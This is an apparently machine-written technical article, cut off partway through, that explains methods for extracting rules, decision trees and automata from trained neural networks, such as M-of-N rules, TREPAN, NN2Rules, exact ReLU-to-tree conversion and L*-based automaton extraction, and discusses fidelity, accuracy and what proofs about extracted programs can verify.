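# Extracting rules and programs from trained neural networks, and what this can verify

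## What is an extracted program, and why would anyone want one?

An extracted program is a readable substitute for a trained neural network, derived from the network and meant to give the same outputs. It may be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, an automaton or ordinary code. The network itself stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers, which people can't read directly or easily prove things about. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to 1988, when Gallant published a routine for extracting if-then rules from a simple network so that an expert system built on the network could explain its conclusions. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and found a burst of activity in the 1990s, followed by a decline and a recent revival. Most of the methods suit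 only shallow networks.

The motives for extraction have changed little. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several, including that a doctor wants to know how a diagnostic system reaches its decisions before trusting it, and that a scientist may find an unnoticed relationship in the data by reading the model. The usual reason for not training a readable model directly is that networks are more accurate on some problems, and some of this accuracy survives extraction. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, tested this on records of 303 heart patients. Their networks classified 84.5% of unseen cases correctly, trees extracted from the networks 81.8%, and trees learned straight from the data by C4.5, a standard program, 71.0%. Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from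 Neural Networks*, doubts that extraction is worthwhile, since the network is itself imperfect and the tree needs a second round of training anyway. On Craven and Shavlik's other three datasets, the extracted trees beat C4.5's by less, between one and three percentage points.

### Weighted sums, and why they resist reading

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

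y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function σ can be a threshold (1 if the total is above zero, otherwise 0), a smooth S-shaped version of it, or the rectifier, ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear step, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones.

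This example uses a single unit with four yes/no inputs, a, b, c and d, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The weights are 4, 3, 3 and 1.5, and the unit fires (outputs 1) when the weighted sum exceeds 5. Most people can work out what the unit does from these numbers. Any two of a, b and c are enough to make it fire, none of them is enough alone, and d's weight looks too small to matter much.

This quickly stops being easy as units are added. One reason, Craven notes, is the number of weights, which ran to hundreds or thousands in a typical network of 1996. Adding layers makes it harder still, because the effect of one input on the output then depends on the values of the other inputs, and no weight has a meaning by itself. Networks also tend to form distributed representations, in which a concept that a person would recognise corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes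 part in many other patterns.

### Why weights resist proof

Proving something about a system requires a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. For networks, it usually pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs, for example "if no pixel differs from this photograph by more than 1/255, the label stays the same". Verification is a proof that the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition. An input that meets the input condition but violates the output condition is a counterexample. Testing checks a sample of inputs, so it can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out unless the sample includes every input that meets the input condition.

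Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, study whether, given linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, any permitted input leads to an output that satisfies the output constraints. If those constraints describe the forbidden outputs, such an input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output. The problem is difficult because each ReLU unit either passes its total through or outputs zero. Once that choice is fixed for every unit, only a set of linear inequalities remains, which a computer solves quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, roughly 10⁹⁰. Sälzer and Lange prove the problem NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case. It remains NP-hard for networks with one layer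 and one output.

Practical verifiers do far better than trying every pattern because they compute bounds on each unit's output, which lets them discard huge numbers of patterns at once, but they still run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls network verification an open problem. One of its benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. With 1,000 seconds per task, the competition's winning verifier failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks. The networks in the competition include aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 300 units and an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whose specifications cover only small changes to pixels.

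### Rules, trees, automata and code

An extracted program replaces the network's weights with a form that is easier to read and to prove things about. The simplest form is a set of if-then rules, or a rule list, where the first rule whose condition holds is the one that applies. A useful compact variety is the M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N conditions do. For example, "at least two of a, b, c" abbreviates "a and b, or a and c, or b and c".

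A decision tree applies one test at a time. In an example Craven made up, the root checks the result of a heart patient's resting ECG, one branch then checks whether cholesterol is above 200, and each path ends in a leaf marked "disease" or "okay". Each path from root to leaf amounts to one if-then rule. A finite automaton suits sequences. It has finitely many states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Two states are enough to decide whether a string of digits contains an even number of 1s. Code is the most expressive target, with loops, arithmetic and memory.

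These forms differ in how much they help with proof. One can check a property of a tree leaf by leaf, and standard algorithms decide whether two automata accept the same strings. No general method settles every question about arbitrary code, though short programs are often manageable. Size matters at least as much as form. Iqbal's method builds rules for each unit and substitutes them into one another, layer by layer. Iqbal concedes that the resulting rules would be as incomprehensible as the network until a further step simplifies them.

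An exact translation always exists for a network with finitely many possible inputs and outputs, as Craven points out, because a rule can list each case. The example unit fires exactly when at least two of a, b and c are on, or when a and d are both on. Extraction usually gives up some of this exactness to get something shorter. Here the natural short version drops d:

| Inputs that are on | Weighted sum | Unit fires | "At least two of a, b, c" |
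|---|---|---|---|
| none, or any one alone | at most 4 | no | no |
| a, b | 7 | yes | yes |
| a, c | 7 | yes | yes |
| b, c | 6 | yes | yes |
| b, d | 4.5 | no | no |
| c, d | 4.5 | no | no |
| a, d | 5.5 | yes | **no** |
| any three, or all four | at least 7.5 | yes | yes |

The rule agrees with the unit on 15 of the 16 possible inputs and fails when a and d alone are on. According to Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, most errors in extracted rules arise this way, because the rules omit low-weight links whose effects add up.

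### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity measures how often an extracted program P gives the same output as the original network N, on inputs x drawn from some distribution D:

fidelity = Pr[P(x) = N(x)], with x drawn from D

In practice, researchers estimate fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the two agree. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the short rule has a fidelity of 15/16, or 93.75%. But fidelity is defined relative to a distribution of inputs, so it can change when the distribution does. If a and d are on together with everything else off half the time, the same rule has a fidelity of 50%, and if that never happens, it has a fidelity of 100%.

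Accuracy replaces the network in the formula with the right answer, h(x):

accuracy = Pr[P(x) = h(x)], with x drawn from D

If the unit's designers wanted it to fire when at least two of a, b and c are on, and training fell slightly short, the rule is 100% accurate and the unit only 93.75%. If they also wanted it to fire for a and d, the unit is 100% accurate and the rule 93.75%. The fidelity is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the right answer.

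Zhou calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Wherever the network makes a mistake, a program can copy the mistake and lose accuracy, or correct it and lose fidelity. In Craven and Shavlik's results, the trees extracted for heart disease agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases but were right on only 81.8%. On a task of recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins, the extracted trees were right slightly more often (87.6%) than they agreed with their networks (85.7%).

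### The 1995 taxonomy

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). It sorted methods by the form of the rules, how much of the network's internals the method uses, the quality of the rules, the computation required, and whether the method works across different kinds of network. Later surveys mostly kept the criterion based on use of the internals, which divides methods into three groups. Pedagogical methods, now more often called black-box, use only the network's outputs on chosen inputs. Decompositional or white-box methods derive rules for individual units from the weights and internal activity, then combine them. Eclectic methods mix the two. The survey's criteria for rule quality were fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules from different training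 runs classify the same cases alike) and comprehensibility, which researchers usually measure by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

### Explaining, replacing, proving

Zhou objects that this scheme requires every set of rules to have both fidelity and accuracy, even though people extract rules for different purposes. Someone who keeps using the network and wants to understand it needs fidelity, and accuracy is irrelevant. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, goes further and argues that a program that does better than the network is a bad result, because it can hide the network's limitations from the person studying it.

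Someone who plans to replace the network with the extracted program needs accuracy, not fidelity for its own sake. For a policy, which maps the state of an environment to an action, the equivalent of accuracy is how well the policy performs when it is in control. High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance. Bewley cites decision trees fitted to car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

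A third aim, which can accompany either of the other two, is to prove something. A proof about the extracted program is enough if the program replaces the network, but if the network stays in use, the proof must also hold for the network. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* offered an early method that works on the network itself, and Craven and Shavlik note that it can verify whether an M-of-N rule is consistent with a network. It is easy to omit this link to the network, and Bewley questions a 2018 paper by Bastani and colleagues on these grounds. In Bewley's reading, they analysed an extracted tree to prove stability and robustness of the original policy, although they trained the tree on states that may not represent those the original policy encounters.

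The four-input unit shows how a proof about a rule can fail to carry over to the network. Suppose the specification says that the unit must never fire with fewer than two of a, b and c on. The rule "at least two of a, b, c" trivially satisfies this, since the specification only restates it. The unit violates it, because it fires when only a and d are on, with a sum of 5.5. Ten random tests of the unit, with all 16 inputs equally likely, would miss this counterexample slightly more than half the time. If the weight of d is lowered from 1.5 to 1, the sum for a and d drops to exactly 5 and the unit no longer fires. The rule then matches the unit on all 16 inputs, and both satisfy the specification. The rule and its proof are the same in both cases, so examining them cannot show which unit one has. What must someone establish about the link between a program and its network before a proof about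 the program counts as a proof about the network?

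## How are rules and decision trees extracted from a network?

Extracting rules from a network means replacing weighted sums with yes/no conditions. The oldest methods do this one unit at a time. They treat every unit as either fully on or fully off, so each incoming link contributes either its full weight or nothing. They then find the combinations of inputs that raise the unit's sum above its threshold.

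### Subset search

The most direct method checks every combination of links, starting with single links, then pairs, then sets of three and so on. It writes a rule for each combination whose weights add up to more than the threshold, and finally deletes any rule that contains a shorter one.

The four-input unit from the previous section has weights of 4, 3, 3 and 1.5 for a, b, c and d, and a threshold of 5. No single input is enough to reach the threshold, but four pairs are: a and b, a and c, b and c, and a and d. Every set of three or four inputs contains at least one of these pairs, so the search ends with four rules, which match the unit on all 16 input combinations.

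Negative weights complicate this, because an input with a negative weight can switch the unit off. Towell and Shavlik's version, called SUBSET, finds sets of positive links that exceed the threshold, then looks for the smallest sets of negative links that would cancel each one. The resulting rule holds when the whole positive set is on and no cancelling set is completely on.

Searching every set of links becomes impractical as a unit gains links, because a unit with n links has 2ⁿ sets. That is 16 sets for four links and about a million for 20. One of Towell and Shavlik's networks had 228 inputs, and a unit linked to all of them would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸ sets. A more efficient search can skip many sets, but sometimes the list of rules is itself very long. If a unit has 20 equal weights and fires when at least 10 inputs are on, an exact list of if-then rules needs one rule for each way of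 choosing 10 inputs from 20, or 184,756 rules.

Practical versions therefore limit the length or number of rules. Saito and Nakano's early method, published in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule. According to Towell and Shavlik, it still produced more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs. SUBSET instead limits the number of rules per unit. With either limit, the rules may no longer match the unit's behavior.

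### M-of-N rules

"At least 10 of these 20" is a single M-of-N rule. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often contained such patterns in disguise, and designed a second method to look for them directly. It assumes that links with similar weights are interchangeable, and has six steps:

1. Cluster the links into each unit by weight. Each link starts in its own cluster, and the two closest clusters merge repeatedly until no two are within a set distance (Towell and Shavlik used 0.25).
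2. Replace each weight with the average of its cluster.
3. Drop the clusters that cannot change whether the unit fires, and those that never do so on the training examples.
4. Retrain the biases, which set the thresholds, while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of its remaining inputs with the threshold.
6. Simplify the rule into plain M-of-N form if this takes no more than five rules.

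The last step can turn one awkward rule into a few readable ones. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. The step replaces this with three rules, under which the unit fires if two of B, C, D and E are true, if one of them and two of X, Y and Z are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true.

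For the four-input unit, the result depends on the clustering distance. At 0.25, b and c form one cluster, while a and d stay separate. Averaging changes nothing, since the weights of b and c are already equal. If the training examples include the case where only a and d are on, the method keeps d and produces two rules that match the unit exactly: "a and at least one of b, c, d" and "b and c".

A coarser distance of 1.25 puts a, b and c into one cluster with an average weight of 3.33. Before the averaging, a and d together reached 5.5 and fired the unit. Afterwards, d plus any one of the others reaches only 4.83, while any two of the others exceed 5 without d. Since d no longer affects whether the unit fires, step 3 removes it, and retraining the threshold can't restore it. The method ends with "at least two of a, b, c", the short rule that is wrong on one input in 16. The error came from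 the averaging, since step 3 was correct for the weights it received.

Even at the finer distance, step 3 can lose d in another way. The only input on which d matters has a and d on and all others off. If the training set doesn't include that input, the method drops d as unnecessary.

The method is far faster than subset search, because its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of links rather than exponentially. But it needs a special kind of network, which Towell and Shavlik made by translating rules written by experts into a network with a named unit for each concept. They then trained the network on data and extracted the corrected rules. If training changes what a unit responds to, the unit's name becomes misleading.

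### Two tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tried both methods on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters among 106 DNA sequences of 57 letters, half of which were promoters. The rules they had taken from the biological literature were too strict to match any of the promoters. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA, in 1,000 sequences of 60 letters.

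On promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than rules learned without a network. On splice junctions, they were not significantly more accurate than C4.5, the standard tree-learning program. The M-of-N rule sets were much shorter than SUBSET's on both tasks. SUBSET produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, whereas one M-of-N set for promoters had nine, extracted from a network with about 3,000 links. Towell and Shavlik admit that these nine rules are "somewhat murky", and several are still weighted sums.

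The M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 86 to 87% for SUBSET. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from examples used in the extraction. The M-of-N rules agreed with the network much less often when it was wrong, only 10% of the time on promoters and 31% on splice junctions.

Towell and Shavlik's explanation is that extraction removes small weights that the network learned from quirks of the training data. That helps anyone who wants to replace the network with rules, but the rules then leave out most of the mistakes that someone studying the network would look for.

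### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree using the network only to label inputs. It is a black-box method that doesn't use the weights, so it would work on any classifier. An ordinary tree learner divides a fixed set of examples at every test, so it chooses the tests near the bottom of the tree from very few examples. TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and label them with the network.

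It begins by replacing the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. It then repeatedly picks the leaf where another test could improve fidelity most, according to the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at leaf n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. At the chosen leaf, TREPAN collects at least 1,000 inputs, generating new ones to make up the number. To generate an input, it draws each feature at random from the values in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to that leaf.

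To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates inputs by which of the two outputs the network gives them. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one, as long as the separation improves. TREPAN ends a branch when, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same output. Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 tests.

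On the four-input unit, with all inputs equally likely, the best single condition is a, with a gain ratio (the measure of separation) of 0.31. The ratio rises to 0.47 for "at least one of a, b" and 0.72 for "at least two of a, b, c", and adding d would lower it. The unit fires on all eight inputs that pass this last test and on one of the eight that fail it. Half the inputs reach the failing branch and one eighth of those are misclassified, so the branch scores ½ × ⅛ = 1/16. TREPAN therefore expands it, and testing whether a and d are both on makes the tree exact. But if the input with only a and d on made up less than 5% of the inputs on that branch, TREPAN could stop there and return just "at least two of a, b, c".

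Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. They averaged the tree sizes over several runs.

| Dataset | Examples | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree | Tests in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
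| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The most impressive result is for protein-coding DNA, where an extracted tree with 10 tests was slightly more accurate than a C4.5 tree with 155. But M-of-N tests are longer than ordinary ones. Counting every condition inside the tests, the extracted tree had 36 on that dataset and the C4.5 tree had 155. On promoters, the extracted trees were about twice as long as C4.5's (23.8 conditions against 11.2).

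One weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature of a generated input separately, so a generated patient can combine values that never occur together in real patients. The tree may use some of its 15 tests to describe the network's behaviour in such cases.

Iqbal's method combines querying the network with examining its individual units. It runs the training examples through the network, records each unit's inputs and outputs, and uses C4.5 to learn a small decision tree for each unit. This avoids the exponential search, but each tree reflects only the cases its unit received.

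### Exact rule lists

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) discards nothing, so its rule lists are long. It requires categorical inputs, so numerical inputs must first be divided into ranges. It also handles ReLU units, which are not simply on or off. For each unit, it stores a list of conditions on the inputs, each paired with the linear formula that the unit computes when the condition holds.

Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. Each word below is 1 if it describes the tomato and 0 if not:

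n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network outputs "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least zero. If the tomato is yellow, the sum inside n₁ is at most −2 and the sum inside n₂ is at most 0, so both units output zero and the total is −1. Both units also output zero if the tomato is red and small. If it is red and either medium or big, both units output 1 and the total is 1. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule "ripe if red and not small".

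For larger networks, the method works forward one layer at a time. At each unit, it takes the conditions from all the units feeding in, keeps the combinations that can all be true at once, adds up the matching formulas and finds what further conditions determine whether the unit is on. The number of combinations could grow very large, so Lal and Mithal limit it by writing every rule with its features in the same fixed order. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. The fixed order may split one natural rule into several.

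Lal and Mithal tested this on networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The exact lists have 100% fidelity by construction. They also made shortened lists, which keep only the rules that apply to at least one training example. The table gives the number of rules for a positive answer.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in exact list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Its fidelity where the network is wrong |
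|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

A network with nine hidden units produced 12,802 rules on the income data, too many for a person to read. Removing 96% of them lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point. However, a shortened list can misrepresent the network's mistakes even when overall fidelity is high. On the nursery data, shortening removed only 38 of 280 rules and overall fidelity stayed at 98.5%, but the shortened list disagreed with the network on almost half of the network's mistakes.

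Lal and Mithal report that TREPAN had lower fidelity than the shortened lists on three of the four datasets. But they used a simplified version without generated inputs, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

Proof doesn't require the exact lists in these cases, because a computer can run all 108,864 possible inputs through such a small network and check each output. This doesn't work when the inputs are continuous numbers, because there are too many to list.

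### Rewriting a ReLU network as a tree

A ReLU network with continuous inputs can also be translated exactly into a decision tree. The network is linear once every unit's on-off state is fixed, so the tree can test the units one by one, starting with the first layer. Each test checks whether a weighted sum of the original inputs is above zero, and each leaf holds the linear formula for that pattern of on-off states. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that turns a network with n units into a tree of depth n. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent tree of this kind.

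For example, a network with two units can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its tree first tests whether x is above zero, then whether −x is. Two tests give four leaves, but the units are never both on, and they are both off only when x is zero. The tree therefore reduces to essentially "if x is positive, output x, otherwise output −x".

The number of on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of units, but many never occur, as in the example. A better guide to the tree's size is the number of linear regions, the pieces of the input space on which the network follows one formula. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) analyzes a network with two inputs and six hidden units. The first two units divide the plane into four quadrants, and the other four cut one quadrant into 11 pieces. The whole network has 22 regions, compared with 64 conceivable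 patterns.

The number of regions can multiply with each added layer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) cites a bound which implies that a network with two inputs and two layers of eight units can have nearly 600 regions. A third layer of eight units multiplies this by 16, to more than 9,000. A tree that reproduces the network's numerical output needs at least one leaf for each distinct formula. A tree that only reproduces a classifier's decisions can have fewer leaves if neighbouring regions lead to the same class, since their leaves can merge.

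Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, made such trees practical for small controllers. Their algorithm adds a test only if both outcomes are possible for inputs that reach that point, so it never builds impossible branches. They show that the size of the tree then grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the width of the network's widest hidden layer. The network stays in control, but they can verify the tree instead because both output the same action for every input. Verification was up to 21 times faster on MountainCar, a simulated car that has to rock its way up a hill, and up to twice as fast on CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

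Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, build only the branches that training examples reach. This saves a lot of work, because a thousand examples can produce at most a thousand activation patterns, however many units the network has. In their tests, the running time of an exact method from 2020 grew as roughly the 19th power of the number of hidden units. For their algorithm, RENTT, the exponent was between 1.3 and 1.5. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes but need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The networks they used for their main datasets were much smaller, with hidden layers of eight and four units in most cases and 64 and 32 in the largest.

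Monke and colleagues describe the tree as exactly equivalent to the network, which is true, apart from rounding, for patterns in the training data. An input with a new pattern has no branch to follow until someone adds one. A proof about the tree as built therefore covers only the regions that contain training data, and leaves out the unfamiliar inputs where a safety property is most likely to fail. The trees are also hard to read, because every test can involve all the inputs, and Monke and colleagues concede that the trees are about as complex as the networks. They use the trees to calculate how much each input contributed to a decision.

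### Rule extraction in 2026

Most recent methods still aim for short, approximate rules. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves them from 100 candidate rule sets. It recombines and mutates these over 200 generations, favouring those that best match the outputs of a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. On three medical datasets, also rewarding short rule sets cut the average number of conditions from between 39 and 197 to between 1.5 and 14, usually with little loss of accuracy and sometimes with a gain.

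Kodavanti and colleagues report only accuracy, but we can infer something about fidelity from their breast cancer results. In one experiment, they trained the network on the middle 80% of the data and set aside the cases with extreme values. On ordinary test cases, the network was always right and the short rules were right 94.7% of the time, so fidelity was also 94.7%. On the extreme cases, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the rules 92.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those cases.

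Kodavanti and colleagues also tried extracting rules without the original data, using random inputs labelled by the network. The rules' accuracy on ordinary cases fell by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. They suspect that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduce its errors there. If so, part of the drop occurs because the rules match the network more closely on unusual inputs.

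*xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which writes its rules as a logic program, also treats accuracy as a sign of fidelity. On networks with 32 to 128 hidden units, its rules were right in 92.6 to 94% of cases and the networks in 95.1 to 96.3%. Even in the best case, with the network at 96.3% and the rules at 94%, these accuracies guarantee only 90.3% fidelity. The actual figure could be as high as 97.7%, depending on how many mistakes the rules and the network share. *Bern2Edge* (2026) measures fidelity directly and reports 91.8% on a dataset of telescope signals, in a comparison based on a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units.

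Another option is to train the network so that rules are easy to read off. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) does this with units that correspond to operations in a many-valued logic. If every unit meets a certain condition after training, the network is a logical formula. Otherwise, the method approximates the network with a formula and measures the error. The paper overstates the problem with extracting rules after training when it says this always leaves a gap in fidelity, since NN2Rules and the exact trees leave none. However, NN2Rules produces thousands of rules for nine hidden units, and the exact trees are as complicated as the network.

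## How is a recurrent network turned into an automaton or a short program?

The networks in the previous section receive all their inputs at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the state vector h, and updates it after each symbol x with the same function f. A second function g turns the current vector into an output:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

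A finite automaton works in the same way, except that its state can take only finitely many values, so a table can replace f. Extracting an automaton therefore requires sorting the network's vectors into a small number of groups that behave alike. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, a 2026 paper, traces the idea to Giles and colleagues, who clustered the vectors in work from 1991 and 1992. Their method succeeded on networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a benchmark of seven simple languages, each a set of strings of 0s and 1s. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it.

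### A two-state language by hand

Take the language of all strings with an odd number of 1s. Its automaton has two states, even and odd. Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 changes nothing. A recurrent network with a single number as its state can do almost the same:

h′ = |0.9h − x|

It starts at h = 0 and accepts the string if h ends above 0.5. This is what happens when the network and the automaton read 1011:

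| Symbol read | h | Network accepts | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | no | even |
| 1 | 1 | yes | odd |
| 0 | 0.9 | yes | odd |
| 1 | 0.19 | no | even |
| 1 | 0.829 | yes | odd |

The factor 0.9 represents the kind of flaw that imperfect training can leave. In the odd state, each 0 reduces h by a tenth. After a 1 and six 0s, h is 0.531. A seventh 0 reduces it to 0.478, and the network wrongly rejects the string, which contains a single 1. The network and the automaton agree on all 255 strings of up to seven symbols, and on all but two of the 256 strings of eight.

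### Cutting the state space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide the output range of each unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the state space into q^N cells. Their algorithm starts in the cell that contains the network's initial state vector, feeds in each symbol and records which cell the network moves to. Every new cell becomes a state of the automaton, and the first vector to reach a cell represents the whole cell. The search ends when no transition leads to a new cell, and a standard procedure then merges redundant states.

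With q = 2, the parity network's state space has one cell below 0.5 and one above. The search needs four steps. From h = 0, a 0 stays in the lower cell and a 1 leads to h = 1 in the upper cell. From h = 1, a 0 leads to 0.9, still in the upper cell, and a 1 leads to 0.1 in the lower one. The result is the two-state parity automaton, which does not match the network's behavior. The search missed the mismatch because 0.9 is in the same cell as 1, so it did not continue from 0.9. With q = 20, the shrinking values of h fall into separate cells, so the search follows them below 0.5 and shows that the network rejects a 1 followed by seven 0s.

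The choice of q therefore affects which automaton is extracted. Omlin and Giles recommend raising q from 2 and keeping the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. They tested this on networks with eight units, trained on 1,000 strings from a language with a ten-state automaton. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks were wrong 4.59% of the time, the automata chosen this way 0.02%, and the automata from larger values of q 4.41%. The chosen automata therefore disagreed with their networks on about 4.6% of these strings, and nearly all the disagreements were network errors. Omlin and Giles attribute these errors to the networks' internal states becoming less stable as strings get longer, which cannot happen in an automaton.

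The number of cells is a more serious problem. Eight units with three intervals each give 6,561 cells, but 50 units with two intervals each give about 10¹⁵. The search visits only the cells it can reach, but even these can be too many. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran the method with two intervals per unit on networks with 50 or more units per layer, trained on languages that ten-state automata can recognize. The method had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

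### L* with a network as teacher

Weiss and colleagues' own method uses L*, an algorithm for learning automata that Dana Angluin published in 1987, and doesn't fix the cells in advance. L* learns from a "teacher" that can answer whether a given string belongs to the language (a membership query) and whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

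L* keeps a table in which each row is a string and each column is an ending to add to it. Two strings count as the same state if they get the same answers with every ending tried so far. Once every one-symbol extension of a state matches a state already in the table, L* has a complete automaton and submits it as an equivalence query. A counterexample provides a new ending, which splits at least one state in two.

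L* needs five membership queries to propose its first automaton for the parity network. The network rejects the empty string and 0, so L* treats them as the same state. The network accepts 1, so 1 is a new state. It also accepts 10, which matches 1, and rejects 11, which matches the empty string. L* then proposes the two-state parity automaton.

A network can answer membership queries simply by reading the string. Equivalence queries are much harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare. (A later section covers the general limits of equivalence checking.) Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton called the abstraction. They build it by Omlin and Giles's search, but begin with the entire state space as one cell. They explore the abstraction and the proposed automaton side by side, pairing each cell with the state that the automaton is in at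 that point, and watch for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the proposed automaton classify the current string differently. This string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to revise the automaton.
- One cell ends up paired with two different states of the proposed automaton. Some ending must distinguish those two states, because L* always proposes the smallest automaton for its language. The algorithm adds this ending to the strings that led to the cell and runs them through the network. If the proposed automaton gets any of them wrong, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell was too coarse, so the algorithm splits it and starts the exploration again.

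If the exploration finishes without a conflict, the algorithm accepts the automaton. To split a cell, it trains a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible, to separate the vector that caused the conflict from the others. Each split after the first adds exactly one cell, however many units the network has. Starting from a single cell, the algorithm could easily accept a tiny, wrong automaton, so Weiss and colleagues instead make the first split by cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most. They also give the algorithm one accepted and one rejected string at the start.

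On the parity network, the single initial cell contains both h = 0, paired with even, and h = 1, paired with odd. The empty ending distinguishes these states, and the network classifies both strings as the proposed automaton does. The cell is therefore too coarse, and the algorithm splits it at 0.5. In the second exploration, the states 0.9 and 0.1 fall into the expected cells and have the expected classifications. The algorithm accepts the parity automaton without ever testing a 1 followed by seven 0s.

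Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that even when the abstraction and the proposed automaton agree, the network is not guaranteed to be equivalent to either. Every counterexample is genuine, because the algorithm checks it on the network, but accepting an automaton only means that the search found no counterexample.

### Perfect test scores, wrong language

The method worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven Tomita grammars and recovered the correct automaton every time in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on languages from random automata with five or ten states. For 36 of these networks, extraction ended within 30 seconds with exactly the intended language. Premature acceptance also happened in practice, when the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The average fidelity for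 that network and two similar ones was about 93%, compared with more than 99% for most other groups.

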